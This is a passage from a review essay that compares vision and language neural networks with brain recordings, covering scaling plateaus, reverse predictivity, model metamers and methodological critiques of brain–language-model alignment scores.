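Both scores have a maximum of 1 after correction for noise. The behavioural curve rises towards 1, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation. The neural curve levels off at 0.48, and halving the distance to that limit takes only about 76 times as much computation. The behavioural limit of 1 is a long extrapolation, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

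Adding training pictures improved the match with the brain more than adding parameters did. The best use of a hundredfold increase in computation would be about 25 times as much data and a network four times as large. The kind of picture mattered too. Networks trained only on photographs of places fell below the curve, and training on handwritten digits barely improved the match.

Convolutional networks predicted neurons' responses fairly well even before training, whereas vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images, needed much more data. With enough data, all the networks reached similar scores, and their designs made little difference. This seems to fit the convergence argument, since data made up for different priors, but their scores were still well short of a full match to the brain.

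Linsley and colleagues found that the match with IT declined once networks became accurate enough at classifying photographs. They evaluated published networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on two sets of recordings from IT. In the first set, the match improved until networks classified about 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. The best networks at that level explained about half of the neural variance, and more accurate ones explained less. The second set recorded how neurons responded to different parts of a photograph, and the match again rose and then fell as accuracy increased. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classified photographs better than people, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a much less accurate network from 2019.

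Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta that learns from unlabelled images, and changed one factor at a time. They compared the versions with functional MRI (fMRI) scans of people looking at photographs, and with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows when activity happens. Larger versions predicted the fMRI scans better:

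| Version of DINOv3 | Parameters | Average correlation with brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The average correlations are low because they include many parts of the brain that have little to do with vision. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the correlation at the best-predicted point in the brain was 0.45. Training had a bigger effect than size. It raised that model's average correlation from 0.03 to 0.09, and the model reached half of its final score after 2 per cent of the training.

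To test the effect of experience, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the Large version on 10 million images each, using ordinary photographs taken by people for one, satellite images for another, and microscope images of cells for the third. All three copies matched the brain better as training went on, but the one trained on ordinary photographs matched it best, even in V1. So training on images of the same physical world is enough to produce some of the similarity, and training on images taken from roughly a human viewpoint produces more.

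The model's layers also matched the brain in order. Early layers best predicted V1 and the earliest responses, while later layers best predicted regions farther forward and later responses. An untrained model showed the reverse order, so the design alone does not explain it. During training, the model matched V1 long before it matched the prefrontal cortex, and the regions it matched later tended to be those that grow more between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88). Distance from V1 predicts the order just as well (0.91), and many properties of the cortex change together with that distance, so it is hard to tell which of them explains the order.

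### Why one study finds a rise and another a fall

Part of the disagreement is only about emphasis, because an increase from 0.096 to 0.107 for a network fifty times larger is consistent with a curve near its plateau. Most of that increase came from higher regions such as those in the prefrontal cortex. In V1 and V2, size made little difference beyond the smallest versions. Gokce and Schrimpf likewise found that scale helps later visual areas more than early ones.

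fMRI also measures brain activity more coarsely than electrodes do. A single voxel averages the activity of a hundred thousand neurons or more, which preserves what they have in common and hides how they differ. A network that represents the right broad categories can therefore predict fMRI responses well and still miss much of what individual neurons encode.

The decline that Linsley and colleagues report is harder to dismiss, but it seems to depend on which models and recordings researchers compare. They plot it against accuracy, and networks can become more accurate by using clues that a monkey ignores. Their trend lines also follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, so a few networks have a lot of influence. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) repeated the scaling analysis on eight sets of recordings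 from monkeys and people, and alignment levelled off in all eight. On average across the sets, more accurate classifiers still predicted the brain slightly better, but the gains kept shrinking. Popular models with very different training, such as DINOv3 and CLIP (which learns to match images with captions), reached similar scores. There is therefore strong evidence for a plateau but not for a general decline.

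### How much of the plateau is in the measurement

The height of the plateau depends on the regression as well as the network. Gokce and colleagues found that fitting the regression to more recordings improved predictions more than anything else they tried. On the largest set of monkey recordings, with about 22,000 images, an ordinary linear fit reached a noise-corrected correlation of 0.80, and a more flexible method reached 0.85. Squaring these gives about 64 and 72 per cent of the explainable variance. Their fitted curve for this set levels off above 0.9. The older figure of about half came from much smaller sets of images, so it is not a fixed limit on what current networks contain.

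A better fit shows that the information was somewhere in the network and the regression needed more examples to find it, not that the network became more like a brain. For some noisier recordings, the fitted curves rise to a perfect score although the actual correlations are below 0.5, so it would be rash to take that extrapolation literally.

Gokce and colleagues also trained networks on brain recordings and photographs together. For a small vision transformer, this raised the average correlation from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. Training on one set of recordings usually improved predictions of the others too, so the network was learning something general about visual brains. The small drop in accuracy suggests that matching the brain and classifying images have slightly different best solutions. If image classification alone led to the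 brain's solution, training a network to match the brain should not make it worse at classification.

### A few dimensions that networks and brains share

An average score can't show whether a network matches the brain a little everywhere or very well in one part. To find out, Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner in 2025 split the activity of many image networks into dimensions, meaning independent patterns of variation across images, and measured how well other networks could reproduce each one. Networks with different designs, tasks and random starting weights shared some dimensions, and these best matched fMRI scans of people. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly changed its representational similarity to the brain.

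*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) also found, across 162 models, that dimensions recurring in many models predicted the responses of neurons in macaque IT and human judgments of similarity better than dimensions peculiar to one model. The recurring dimensions mostly distinguished kinds of object, and people found them easy to interpret, while the others had more to do with low-level visual properties.

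*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that networks that did better on ImageNet also matched fMRI scans better and were easier to predict from one another. In brain areas that respond to bodies, a typical model reached about 60 per cent of the noise ceiling.

Yu and colleagues relate generalisation, brain match and scale to the local dimension of a network's representation, which describes how the number of images within a certain distance of a given image grows with that distance. If doubling the distance doubles the count, the representation is locally one-dimensional, like a string. If the count quadruples, it is two-dimensional, like a sheet. In general, doubling the distance multiplies the count by 2^m, where m is the local dimension. Networks with a lower m generalised better and matched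 the brain better, and larger networks trained on more data had a lower m.

This is the best evidence from vision for the idea that simplicity leads learners to converge on the same solution. But it is a correlation among existing models, and some other factor may give good models a low m, high accuracy and a close match with the brain. Yu and colleagues also compared only each network's 300 strongest patterns of activity. That is reasonable when networks differ in size, but it discards weaker patterns, where networks seem to differ most.

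### Predicting the network from the neurons

Most studies test only whether a network's units can predict neurons. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026) also tests whether the neurons can predict the network's units. This reveals network activity that has no match in the neurons, which ordinary regression ignores. Suppose neurons encode an object's shape and size, and a network encodes both of these plus the background texture and whether there is a watermark. The network can predict the neurons perfectly, but the neurons can predict only two of the network's four variables.

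The recordings came from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques, according to the conference abstract *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025). York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the images, which included 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, faces, chairs and planes, against varied backgrounds. Another 300 showed the same kinds of object as outlines, drawings or artistic variations.

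Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons often had many units that the neurons could not predict. Two monkeys' neurons predicted each other about equally well, so Muzellec and Kar concluded that the asymmetry reflects a real difference between networks and brains. They call the predictable units "common" and the others "unique". The common units were better at predicting behaviour, which makes it less likely that the division is an artefact of the regression.

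The comparison between monkeys is a useful control, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. Similar samples of neurons from two similar brains should predict each other about equally well, even if the samples miss most of what IT encodes. A few hundred sites are a tiny fraction of IT, so unrecorded neurons may encode some of the features of the "unique" units.

*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) analysed fMRI scans of people viewing natural scenes and found information spread over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, from the strongest patterns of activity to very weak ones. Different people shared these dimensions once the researchers had matched up their brains' activity. The weak dimensions therefore aren't just noise, and some of the weak patterns that seem to exist only in a network may exist in brains as well.

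The effect of adversarial training supports Muzellec and Kar's interpretation. An adversarial image contains small changes, often invisible to people, designed to make a network mislabel it. Adversarial training trains a network on such images until small changes no longer affect it much. Neurons' responses predicted the responses of units in adversarially trained networks better than those of units in ordinary networks. Ordinary networks may therefore learn many fragile features that help with familiar photographs but that a brain either doesn't use or never learns.

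### How both results can be true

Chen and Bonner found that networks and brains share a few dimensions, while Muzellec and Kar found that much of a network has no counterpart in the neurons. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist who works on AI, points out that the method used to find the shared dimensions mainly detects strong patterns of activity and barely detects the many weaker ones. Both findings can therefore hold, with a small shared core alongside many dimensions found in only one network.

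For example, if a network has 10,000 dimensions and the variance of the nth is 1/n of the variance of the first, the first ten dimensions have about 30 per cent of the total variance. But a measure such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) squares the variances, and those ten dimensions account for 94 per cent of the sum of the squares. If a network and a brain shared only those ten, CKA could be very high even though 70 per cent of the network's variance lay in other dimensions. Reverse regression tests each unit separately, so it would detect the variance that the brain doesn't share.

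This reconciliation is convincing, and it fits the finding that pairs of AI models match more closely on broad categories than on fine detail. It leaves open whether the weaker dimensions matter. In the study of 162 models, the model-specific dimensions contributed as much as the shared ones to how each model arranged its inputs, so they are not negligible within the model.

Mineault calls this difference in arrangement the geometry gap, and he includes differences in how brains and networks trade capacity against robustness. In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in mouse V1 and found that the variance of the nth dimension was roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α close to 1. They argued that this is a critical value, because a lower α would give the weak dimensions so much activity that a tiny change in the picture could change the response abruptly, while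 a higher α would concentrate activity in a few dimensions and let the code distinguish fewer pictures. Nathan Kong and colleagues found a similar value in macaques, and networks trained to resist small changes in images came closer to it than ordinary ones.

If this argument is right, brains are biased toward codes that are as detailed as possible while remaining smooth, and ordinary training does not give networks this bias. A simplicity prior over functions would not by itself provide it either. Adding the bias through adversarial training makes networks match the brain better, which suggests that its absence explains at least part of the difference between ordinarily trained networks and the brain.

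### The variance that nobody explains

Mineault uses the term "predictive gap" for the roughly half of the variance in IT that networks don't explain. He notes that scores have stayed about the same for ten years and sees no sign that larger and more diverse training sets will raise them. The newer results on fitting suggest the gap is smaller than half when researchers have enough recordings, but some of it appears to be real.

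One likely reason for the imperfect match is that a standard network processes a picture in a single pass, while the visual brain has connections that run backwards and sideways and keep changing the response. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, found that networks explained less than 20 per cent of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) cortex responses from 150 to 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared, much less than for earlier responses. Many difficult objects could be identified from IT responses only at that later stage.

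The problem is not confined to the networks of 2019. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with IT while monkeys either looked at pictures passively or did a recognition task. The networks predicted IT less well during the task, even though they had been trained to recognise objects, and the drop was largest for responses at 170 to 200 milliseconds. The usual tests average responses over time while an animal looks passively, so they may overstate how well the networks match IT.

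The training objective is another possible reason, since IT may serve purposes other than naming objects. In *Distinct contributions of memorability and object recognition*, Ziaee, Ahuja and colleagues also trained networks to predict which images people would remember. These networks explained more of IT's responses, and fewer of their units lacked a counterpart among the neurons. A brain and a network given the same images can therefore keep different information if they use it for different tasks.

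Even a network that predicts a brain area well may do so using units that respond differently from that area. Many networks have units that respond most to faces, bodies or places, as some areas of the human visual cortex do. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* found that these units lacked the stable response profiles of the human areas and were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting brain responses. For example, a regression can predict a face area's responses without using the network's face units, because the relevant information is spread over many other units.

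### Pictures made to expose a difference

Agreement on familiar inputs is weak evidence that two systems compute the same function, so researchers also design pictures that should make the systems respond differently if their functions differ.

In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues used leading models to generate pictures intended to set a neuron's firing to 11 different rates, some of them far outside its normal range. They then showed the pictures to monkeys while recording the neuron. The models had predicted responses to natural images about equally well, but some controlled the neuron better than others. To pass this test, a model must capture what makes the neuron fire more or less, whereas a regression on photographs can succeed by using features that merely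 tend to occur alongside the ones that drive the neuron.

Networks can pass weaker versions of this test. In an earlier experiment described in the review of hierarchical correspondence, Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design patterns that made sites in V4 fire 39 per cent above the highest rate that any natural image produced. This is strong evidence that the network had learned something true about V4, but it doesn't show that the network was right about how V4 responds to every possible change in an image.

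Researchers can instead compare a network with human behaviour by using model metamers. To make one, they choose a photograph, say of a dog, then start from random noise and adjust the pixels until a chosen layer of the network responds almost exactly as it does to the photograph. If the network is insensitive to the same differences as people are, people should also see a dog in the metamer. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues found that metamers made from the late layers of most networks were unrecognisable to people and often looked like noise. The network and the brain clearly compute different functions in such cases, since the network classifies the metamer as a dog and a person doesn't.

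Other networks often couldn't recognise these metamers either, and the ones they did recognise were usually the ones that people recognised. Each network therefore ignores some differences that people and other networks detect. This fits the idea that the networks share a core with people but each has many peculiarities of its own. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise but didn't remove the problem, and a network's score on the usual brain benchmarks poorly predicted how well people could recognise its metamers. In 2025, Linsley and colleagues still listed metamers and visual illusions as things that networks model badly without special measures.

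Evidence from adversarial images is more mixed. The small changes that fool an ordinary network usually have little effect on people, so the two must respond differently to images very close to familiar ones. Networks with adversarial training, however, share more of our weaknesses. In 2023, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo used such networks to design small changes to photographs that reliably altered which object people saw. A network needs to have learned roughly our categories to find changes that work on us.

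### The same answers for different reasons

Networks and people make increasingly similar mistakes on ordinary pictures, as the rising behavioural curve shows. A fair comparison has to allow for accuracy, because any two good observers will agree most of the time. Researchers therefore often use

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

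where agreement means that both observers are right about a picture or both are wrong. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of pictures. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, their error consistency is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. In 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that the best networks had nearly caught up with people in accuracy on distorted pictures, but their mistakes still agreed with people's much less than people's mistakes agreed with each other's. The gap was smaller for networks trained on very large data sets.

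Networks and people can also give similar answers based on different evidence. Linsley and colleagues ran an online game called ClickMe, in which people marked the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object. The team compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best match was a network with adversarial training, which captured about half of the variance in people's marks. More accurate networks matched people less, because they relied on features such as background textures and even watermarks. This can happen because an efficient compressor with enough data starts to use clues that people don't, as Marty and colleagues' experiment with watermarked digits showed.

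Accurate networks can still be trained to see more like people. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the regions that people had marked, the networks' decisions became more like people's and their units matched IT better. The architecture could support a more human-like solution, but ordinary training hadn't selected it. A preference for simple functions therefore leaves room for training choices that bring a network closer to the brain.

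### Does predicting the brain explain it?

In November 2026, the *Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton about whether models that successfully predict brain activity will also help to explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation must include the body (The Transmitter, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, 2026). Teams at Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and elsewhere have already released or started building "foundation models" of human or mouse brains, which are large networks trained on vast amounts of brain data. Stanford's project plans to collect data for five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026) reports doubts about whether the result will be feasible or useful.

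Mineault starts from the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that capable systems tend to converge on similar representations. If they do, a good network is a reasonable first guess about the brain, and neuroscientists can learn most from the places where the two differ. Those differences may reveal what is special about the brain's design and why it handles unfamiliar inputs so well. He points out that neuroscientists could just wait for AI to improve if the hypothesis were exactly true, but he doesn't think it is.

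One argument against relying on prediction is that a model may be as hard to understand as the brain it predicts. The essay *Why neural foundation models work and what they might and might not teach us about the brain* contrasts such models with Newton's laws, which are short enough to explain to a child. Nobody knows whether the features of a huge network have an equally compact description. There is some encouraging evidence for V4, a visual area. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* reports that Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained large models on macaque recordings, then produced a much smaller one that still predicted the neurons' responses better than standard vision models. If this method works in other brain areas, prediction could be a step towards explanation.

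The other objection, made in The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, is that brains evolved together with bodies and that the body shapes what a brain does. Most vision experiments flash still pictures while an animal or a person keeps their eyes fixed. In ordinary life, the eyes move several times a second, and an animal looks at things in order to act on them. A network could therefore match the brain's response to every still picture but miss the part of the function that connects seeing with moving. Gokce and colleagues accept that their results don't cover moving images or input from several senses at once, and that good prediction doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

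In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) proposes using AI models the way biologists use flies and mice. Biologists learn about people from these animals because they can alter them and observe what changes. Under this approach, a network that differs from the brain can still be informative, as long as researchers know where it differs and can change it.

Whether a model's ability to predict brain activity supports the convergence argument depends on what the model was trained on. Comparing a network trained on photographs with neurons tests whether learning from the same world leads to the same solution. Training a foundation model on brain recordings is closer to distillation. Such a model could eventually predict the visual brain almost perfectly without providing evidence that networks trained on the world alone learn the brain's function.

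## How closely language models match the brain's response to language

Developers train language models on text, without any brain recordings, yet a model's internal activity can partly predict how a person's brain responds to the same words. Hammond expects good text prediction to recover something like the brain's language networks. Researchers do find a match in those networks, but simple features of the text can produce much of it in the best-known experiments, and the match stops improving long before the models stop improving.

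### From a story to a score

In these experiments, people listen to a story or read sentences while researchers record their brain activity. fMRI covers the whole brain but measures blood flow, which lags several seconds behind neural activity. Electrodes on the brain's surface detect changes much faster, but researchers can use them only in patients who already need them, usually because of epilepsy. Many studies focus on the language network, a set of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond strongly to sentences and only weakly to made-up words.

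The analysis usually has three steps:

1. Give the model the same text, and record each layer's activity for each token (a word or piece of a word).
2. Match the timing. Electrodes give a separate response to every word. A scanner often takes a second or more per image, so researchers combine the tokens that belong to one image and allow for the delay in blood flow.
3. Fit a regression from one layer's units to each electrode or voxel, and score it on held-out recordings, as in the vision experiments.

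A layer of GPT-2 XL, the model in many of these studies, has 1,600 units, while one of the best-known fMRI experiments has only 384 sentences. With so few sentences, ordinary regression would fit the noise, so most researchers use ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here X is the layer's activity, y is the recording, and λ sets the penalty for large weights.

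Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2022), in *Deep language algorithms predict semantic comprehension from brain activity*, fitted such a mapping to fMRI scans of 101 people who listened to 70 minutes of short stories. GPT-2 predicted brain activity better when people understood a story better, with a correlation of 0.50 between comprehension and prediction accuracy. The predictable activity is therefore related to comprehension and not only to sound. The method also works on unscripted speech. *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* used GPT-2 to predict activity in both the speaker and the listener as five pairs of epilepsy patients talked.

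### What the early recordings showed

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) recorded brain activity from electrodes in nine patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They reported three similarities with GPT-2. The activity contained information about a word before the word began, as if the brain were predicting it. Activity after the word reflected how surprising the word was. GPT-2's contextual codes, which depend on the surrounding words, also predicted the activity better than static codes, which represent a word the same way in every sentence.

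These results show that the brain and the model carry some of the same information about words in context, but not that the brain learned language by predicting the next word or that it calculates its predictions as GPT-2 does. Even the activity before a word is hard to interpret, because neighbouring words are related. After "a cup of", the brain may still be responding to "cup", and a regression could link that response with "tea" even if the brain had predicted nothing. As a more general alternative, Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth have proposed that language models fit brain data because next-word prediction leads them to discover features that are useful for many language tasks. A brain with a different objective might need the same features.

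*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that deeper layers of a language model correspond to later parts of the brain's response, much as the layers of vision models match the visual areas in order.

In the most influential comparison, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings in 2021. GPT-2 XL accounted for 100 per cent of the explainable variance in one set. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain's responses more closely. They concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language, and that AI developers were rapidly converging on designs that might capture key parts of human language processing.

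### A correlation of 0.89

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, seems to support convergence strongly. It compared 630 models with human fMRI scans, using 60 million measurements of similarity. Across 36 language models, similarity to the brain correlated at 0.89 with scores on a set of benchmarks. Across 594 vision models, it correlated at 0.53 with accuracy on ImageNet. Squaring these correlations shows that performance was associated with 79 per cent of the variation in brain similarity among the language models and 28 per cent among the vision models.

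A correlation of 0.89 means that better language models tend to match the brain more closely. It doesn't measure how close any of them is, so it doesn't mean that they are 89 per cent similar to the brain. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 on a benchmark and have brain similarities of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The correlation is a perfect 1, although all three match the brain poorly and the best is only slightly closer than the worst.

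Shen and colleagues' result also can't show why better language models match the brain more closely. These models tend to be larger and have wider layers, and the study measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tends to rise with width. A similar trend between language and vision models weakened considerably when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this effect. The 36 models also provide weaker evidence than 36 independent ones would, since many belong to a few families, such as Qwen and Llama, and some are retrained versions of others.

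Shen and colleagues found almost the same pattern of scores in all four people whose scans they used. For the language models, the correlations between people were at least 0.997. They take this as a sign of universal principles, but the scores would also be nearly the same for every brain if they mostly reflected a property of the models, such as width.

The people in the scanner looked at photographs rather than reading or listening to language, and the language models received a caption for each photograph. The study therefore tests whether captions lead to arrangements in the models similar to those that photographs lead to in the brain, much like the comparisons between language models and vision models. The language models matched most closely in limbic and default-mode regions, which are involved in emotion, memory and abstract thought. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that passive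 viewing reveals little about processes specific to language.

Shen and colleagues also followed the Pythia models, a family of language models with public copies from many stages of training. The models' similarity to the brain began to rise after 1 per cent of training and was stable by about 10 per cent, when scores on two language benchmarks had reached only about half their maximum. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher ability. The order of events is weak evidence for that, because gradual progress may not show up in benchmark scores. If a model's probability for the correct one of two answers rises from 10 to 45 per cent, the model still gets the question wrong.

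### A match that levels off

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared the same family of models with brain recordings from people reading or listening. They tested eight sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens. The match with the brain's language network rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, and then levelled off or declined.

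Models predicted the language network's responses better as they learned grammar. The accuracy of these predictions tracked scores on tests of grammatical rules much more closely than scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving after the match with the brain had levelled off. That makes sense if the language network mainly handles the form of language while other parts of the brain do the reasoning. A model could then become more like some other brain region as it learned to reason, without matching the language network any better.

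Larger models didn't match the brain better when AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the same number of units from each model. Regression usually gives larger models an advantage because they have more units to fit to the brain data. With 128 language-responsive units selected from each model, the average match declined from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

The plateau is well below a full match, but the average hides very large differences between experiments. These are the results for another small model, SmolLM2, after 4 trillion tokens:

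| What people did | Correlation divided by the noise ceiling |
|---|---|
| Read short passages (fMRI) | 1.05 |
| Read eight-word sentences (electrodes) | 0.82 |
| Read unrelated six-word sentences (fMRI) | 0.63 |
| Listened to adapted fairy tales and short stories (fMRI) | 0.13 |
| Listened to spoken stories (fMRI) | 0.05 |

The score above 1 suggests that the estimated ceiling for the first experiment is too low. Because the scores vary so widely, their average of 0.54 is a poor measure of how much of the brain's response to language the model captures.

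Further training also makes models less like people in one aspect of behaviour. People read surprising words more slowly, so the probability a model assigns to each word should predict reading times. These predictions improve early in training, then get worse as models become better than people at predicting the next word. For example, a reader may slow down at an obscure name that appeared thousands of times in a model's training data. This is direct evidence against the idea that more data always bring a model closer to the human function, although reading time is only one output of the brain.

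Shen and colleagues and AlKhamissi and colleagues agree that the match forms early in training. They disagree about whether the better fully trained models are more brain-like, probably in part because they used different measures. On AlKhamissi and colleagues' language recordings, CKA gave similar scores for real sentences and random strings of tokens, and higher scores for untrained models than for trained ones. Regression separated these cases much better. CKA might work better on the far larger set of photographs, but its failure on the language recordings is a good reason not to treat the 0.89 as evidence about the language network.

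### Twenty-five studies and a Platonic prediction

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, capable networks converge on one representation of reality. If the brain shares that representation, larger models should match the brain better, as should models trained on more tasks or more kinds of data. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) checked these predictions against 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 and concluded that the evidence supports the hypothesis.

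The evidence that larger models match the brain better is mixed. Antonello and colleagues found that each doubling of model size improved predictions of brain responses by about the same amount. In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024) also found that similarity to brain responses rose with model size and training data across 23 models. But when another group compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Some of the apparent benefit of size may come from giving the regression used to predict brain responses more variables to work with.

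Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as requests, improved the match with brain responses by an average of 6 per cent in one study that the review covers, but another study that controlled for model size found no significant difference. A third study found that models trained on only 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, came close to the best match, and that better next-word prediction did not improve it further. This supports the idea that the match doesn't require large amounts of text, but not the prediction that it keeps improving as models become more capable. Both the third study and the one that found the 6 per cent improvement used a way of testing regressions that has turned out to be unreliable.

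### What a clock could predict

Brain activity changes slowly, especially in fMRI, so two recordings made close together tend to be similar whatever the person is reading. If an experiment uses four-sentence passages and researchers randomly assign sentences to the training and test sets, most test sentences will have neighbours from the same passage in the training set. A regression can then do well just by predicting roughly the same brain response as a few seconds earlier.

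Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) warned in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* that high scores might not reflect shared language processing. In a larger analysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), the same group built a model that contains no language. It gives similar codes to moments close together in the same passage and unrelated codes to different passages. With random splits, it predicted the three sets of recordings from the 2021 study as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When the group held out whole passages, the language-free model's score fell to zero by design. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed well above zero.

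The main findings of the 2021 study did not hold under the better test. Among models that take context into account, those that were better at predicting the next word were no longer better at predicting brain responses. Models that use only the preceding words, like GPT-2, no longer consistently did better than models that use words on both sides. In two of the three data sets, the pattern across GPT-2 XL's layers could also reverse, so that the layers that had predicted brain responses worst now predicted them best.

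Holding out whole passages doesn't remove every simple explanation. Hadidi and colleagues made another model from just the position of each sentence or word and the word rate, meaning the number of words per sentence or scan. They measured how much of GPT-2 XL's success these features could account for:

shared part = 1 − [R²(both together) − R²(simple features)] / R²(GPT-2 XL)

For example, if the simple features explain 9 per cent of the variance, GPT-2 XL explains 10 per cent and the two together explain 10.5 per cent, then GPT-2 XL adds only 1.5 points. The shared part is 1 − 0.015/0.10, or 85 per cent. These were the actual results:

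| Recordings | Simple features | Shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people reading short passages (fMRI) | Position, word rate and static word codes | Over 85% |
| 5 people reading 52 sentences (electrodes) | Position and word rate | Over 80% |
| 5 people listening to 8 stories (fMRI) | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% |

The same explanation applies to the high scores of untrained models, which Schrimpf and colleagues took in 2021 as a sign that the transformer architecture itself makes a network more brain-like. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for more than 98 per cent of what an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict. When AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics, untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones. Their experiments suggest that position helps explain this too, because untrained networks did best when they combined information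 across tokens and encoded each token's position, which could let a network with random weights track its place in a sentence.

The match may still have something to do with language, even with an overlap of 85 per cent. In the experiment with single sentences, activity at many electrodes grows from word to word as the person builds up the meaning, so it increases with both a word's position and the amount of meaning built up. Hadidi and colleagues accept that the data can't separate the two. The overlap shows that these recordings are poor evidence for any particular account of what models and brains share.

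### How far the criticism reaches

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who works on language models, reviewed a preprint of the analysis (Nastase 2025, *Open reviews*). He called the criticism of random splits "unequivocally correct" but warned against using it to dismiss the whole field. He checked a sample of other work and found that most of it, including the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, kept neighbouring moments together when splitting the data. He also pointed out that Caucheteux and King had found the link between next-word prediction and brain predictivity in about 100 people, compared with 5 to 10 in each data set that Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed.

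The published version makes weaker claims than the preprint. The preprint's title said that "illusions of alignment" emerge from fragile methods, while the final title says only that spurious alignment "can" emerge. Hadidi and colleagues found random splits in only one of 28 studies that used other recordings. They write that the wider evidence on next-word prediction is mixed but leans positive, and that larger studies with longer stories often find the link. They also concede that small, noisy data sets may put large models at a disadvantage.

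*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) addressed a different concern, that any sufficiently long list of numbers might fit brain responses. The match between models and brain responses persisted after the number of dimensions was reduced and when similarity was measured in other ways, and it was specific to models trained on human language.

The match between language models and brains is real, but there is only a weak case that it grows with the models' ability or reflects the same processing. Different features of a text can produce the same score, so *Back to the Feature* argues that researchers should examine which dimensions of a model's activity contribute to the match instead of summarising it in a single number.

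### Who did what to whom

A model can match brain responses to ordinary stories well by tracking which words occur, because passages about different things use different words. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) found that word meanings contribute more than sentence structure to the match between models and the brain's language network. It also cites evidence that the network responds as strongly to sentences with scrambled words as to normal ones, provided that nearby words still go together. People can often work out what a scrambled sentence was meant to say, so a better test uses pairs such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", where reordering the words changes the meaning but keeps the sentence grammatical.

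Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, designed 108 sentences for this purpose, in six groups of 18. Each group began with a sentence such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". The others added details, replaced a word, or swapped the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Swapping the roles changes the event but keeps nearly all the words, while adding details changes more of the words but leaves the event mostly the same.

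The researchers scanned 39 native English speakers and kept the data from 30, after excluding seven for poor scores on comprehension questions and two for moving too much. Each person read every sentence up to four times in a powerful 7-tesla scanner. Fodor and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the brain's arrangement of the sentences with arrangements from four kinds of model:

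- The averaging model takes the mean of the static codes for a sentence's words, so it ignores their order.
- The transformer result is the average for five models, including one of OpenAI's.
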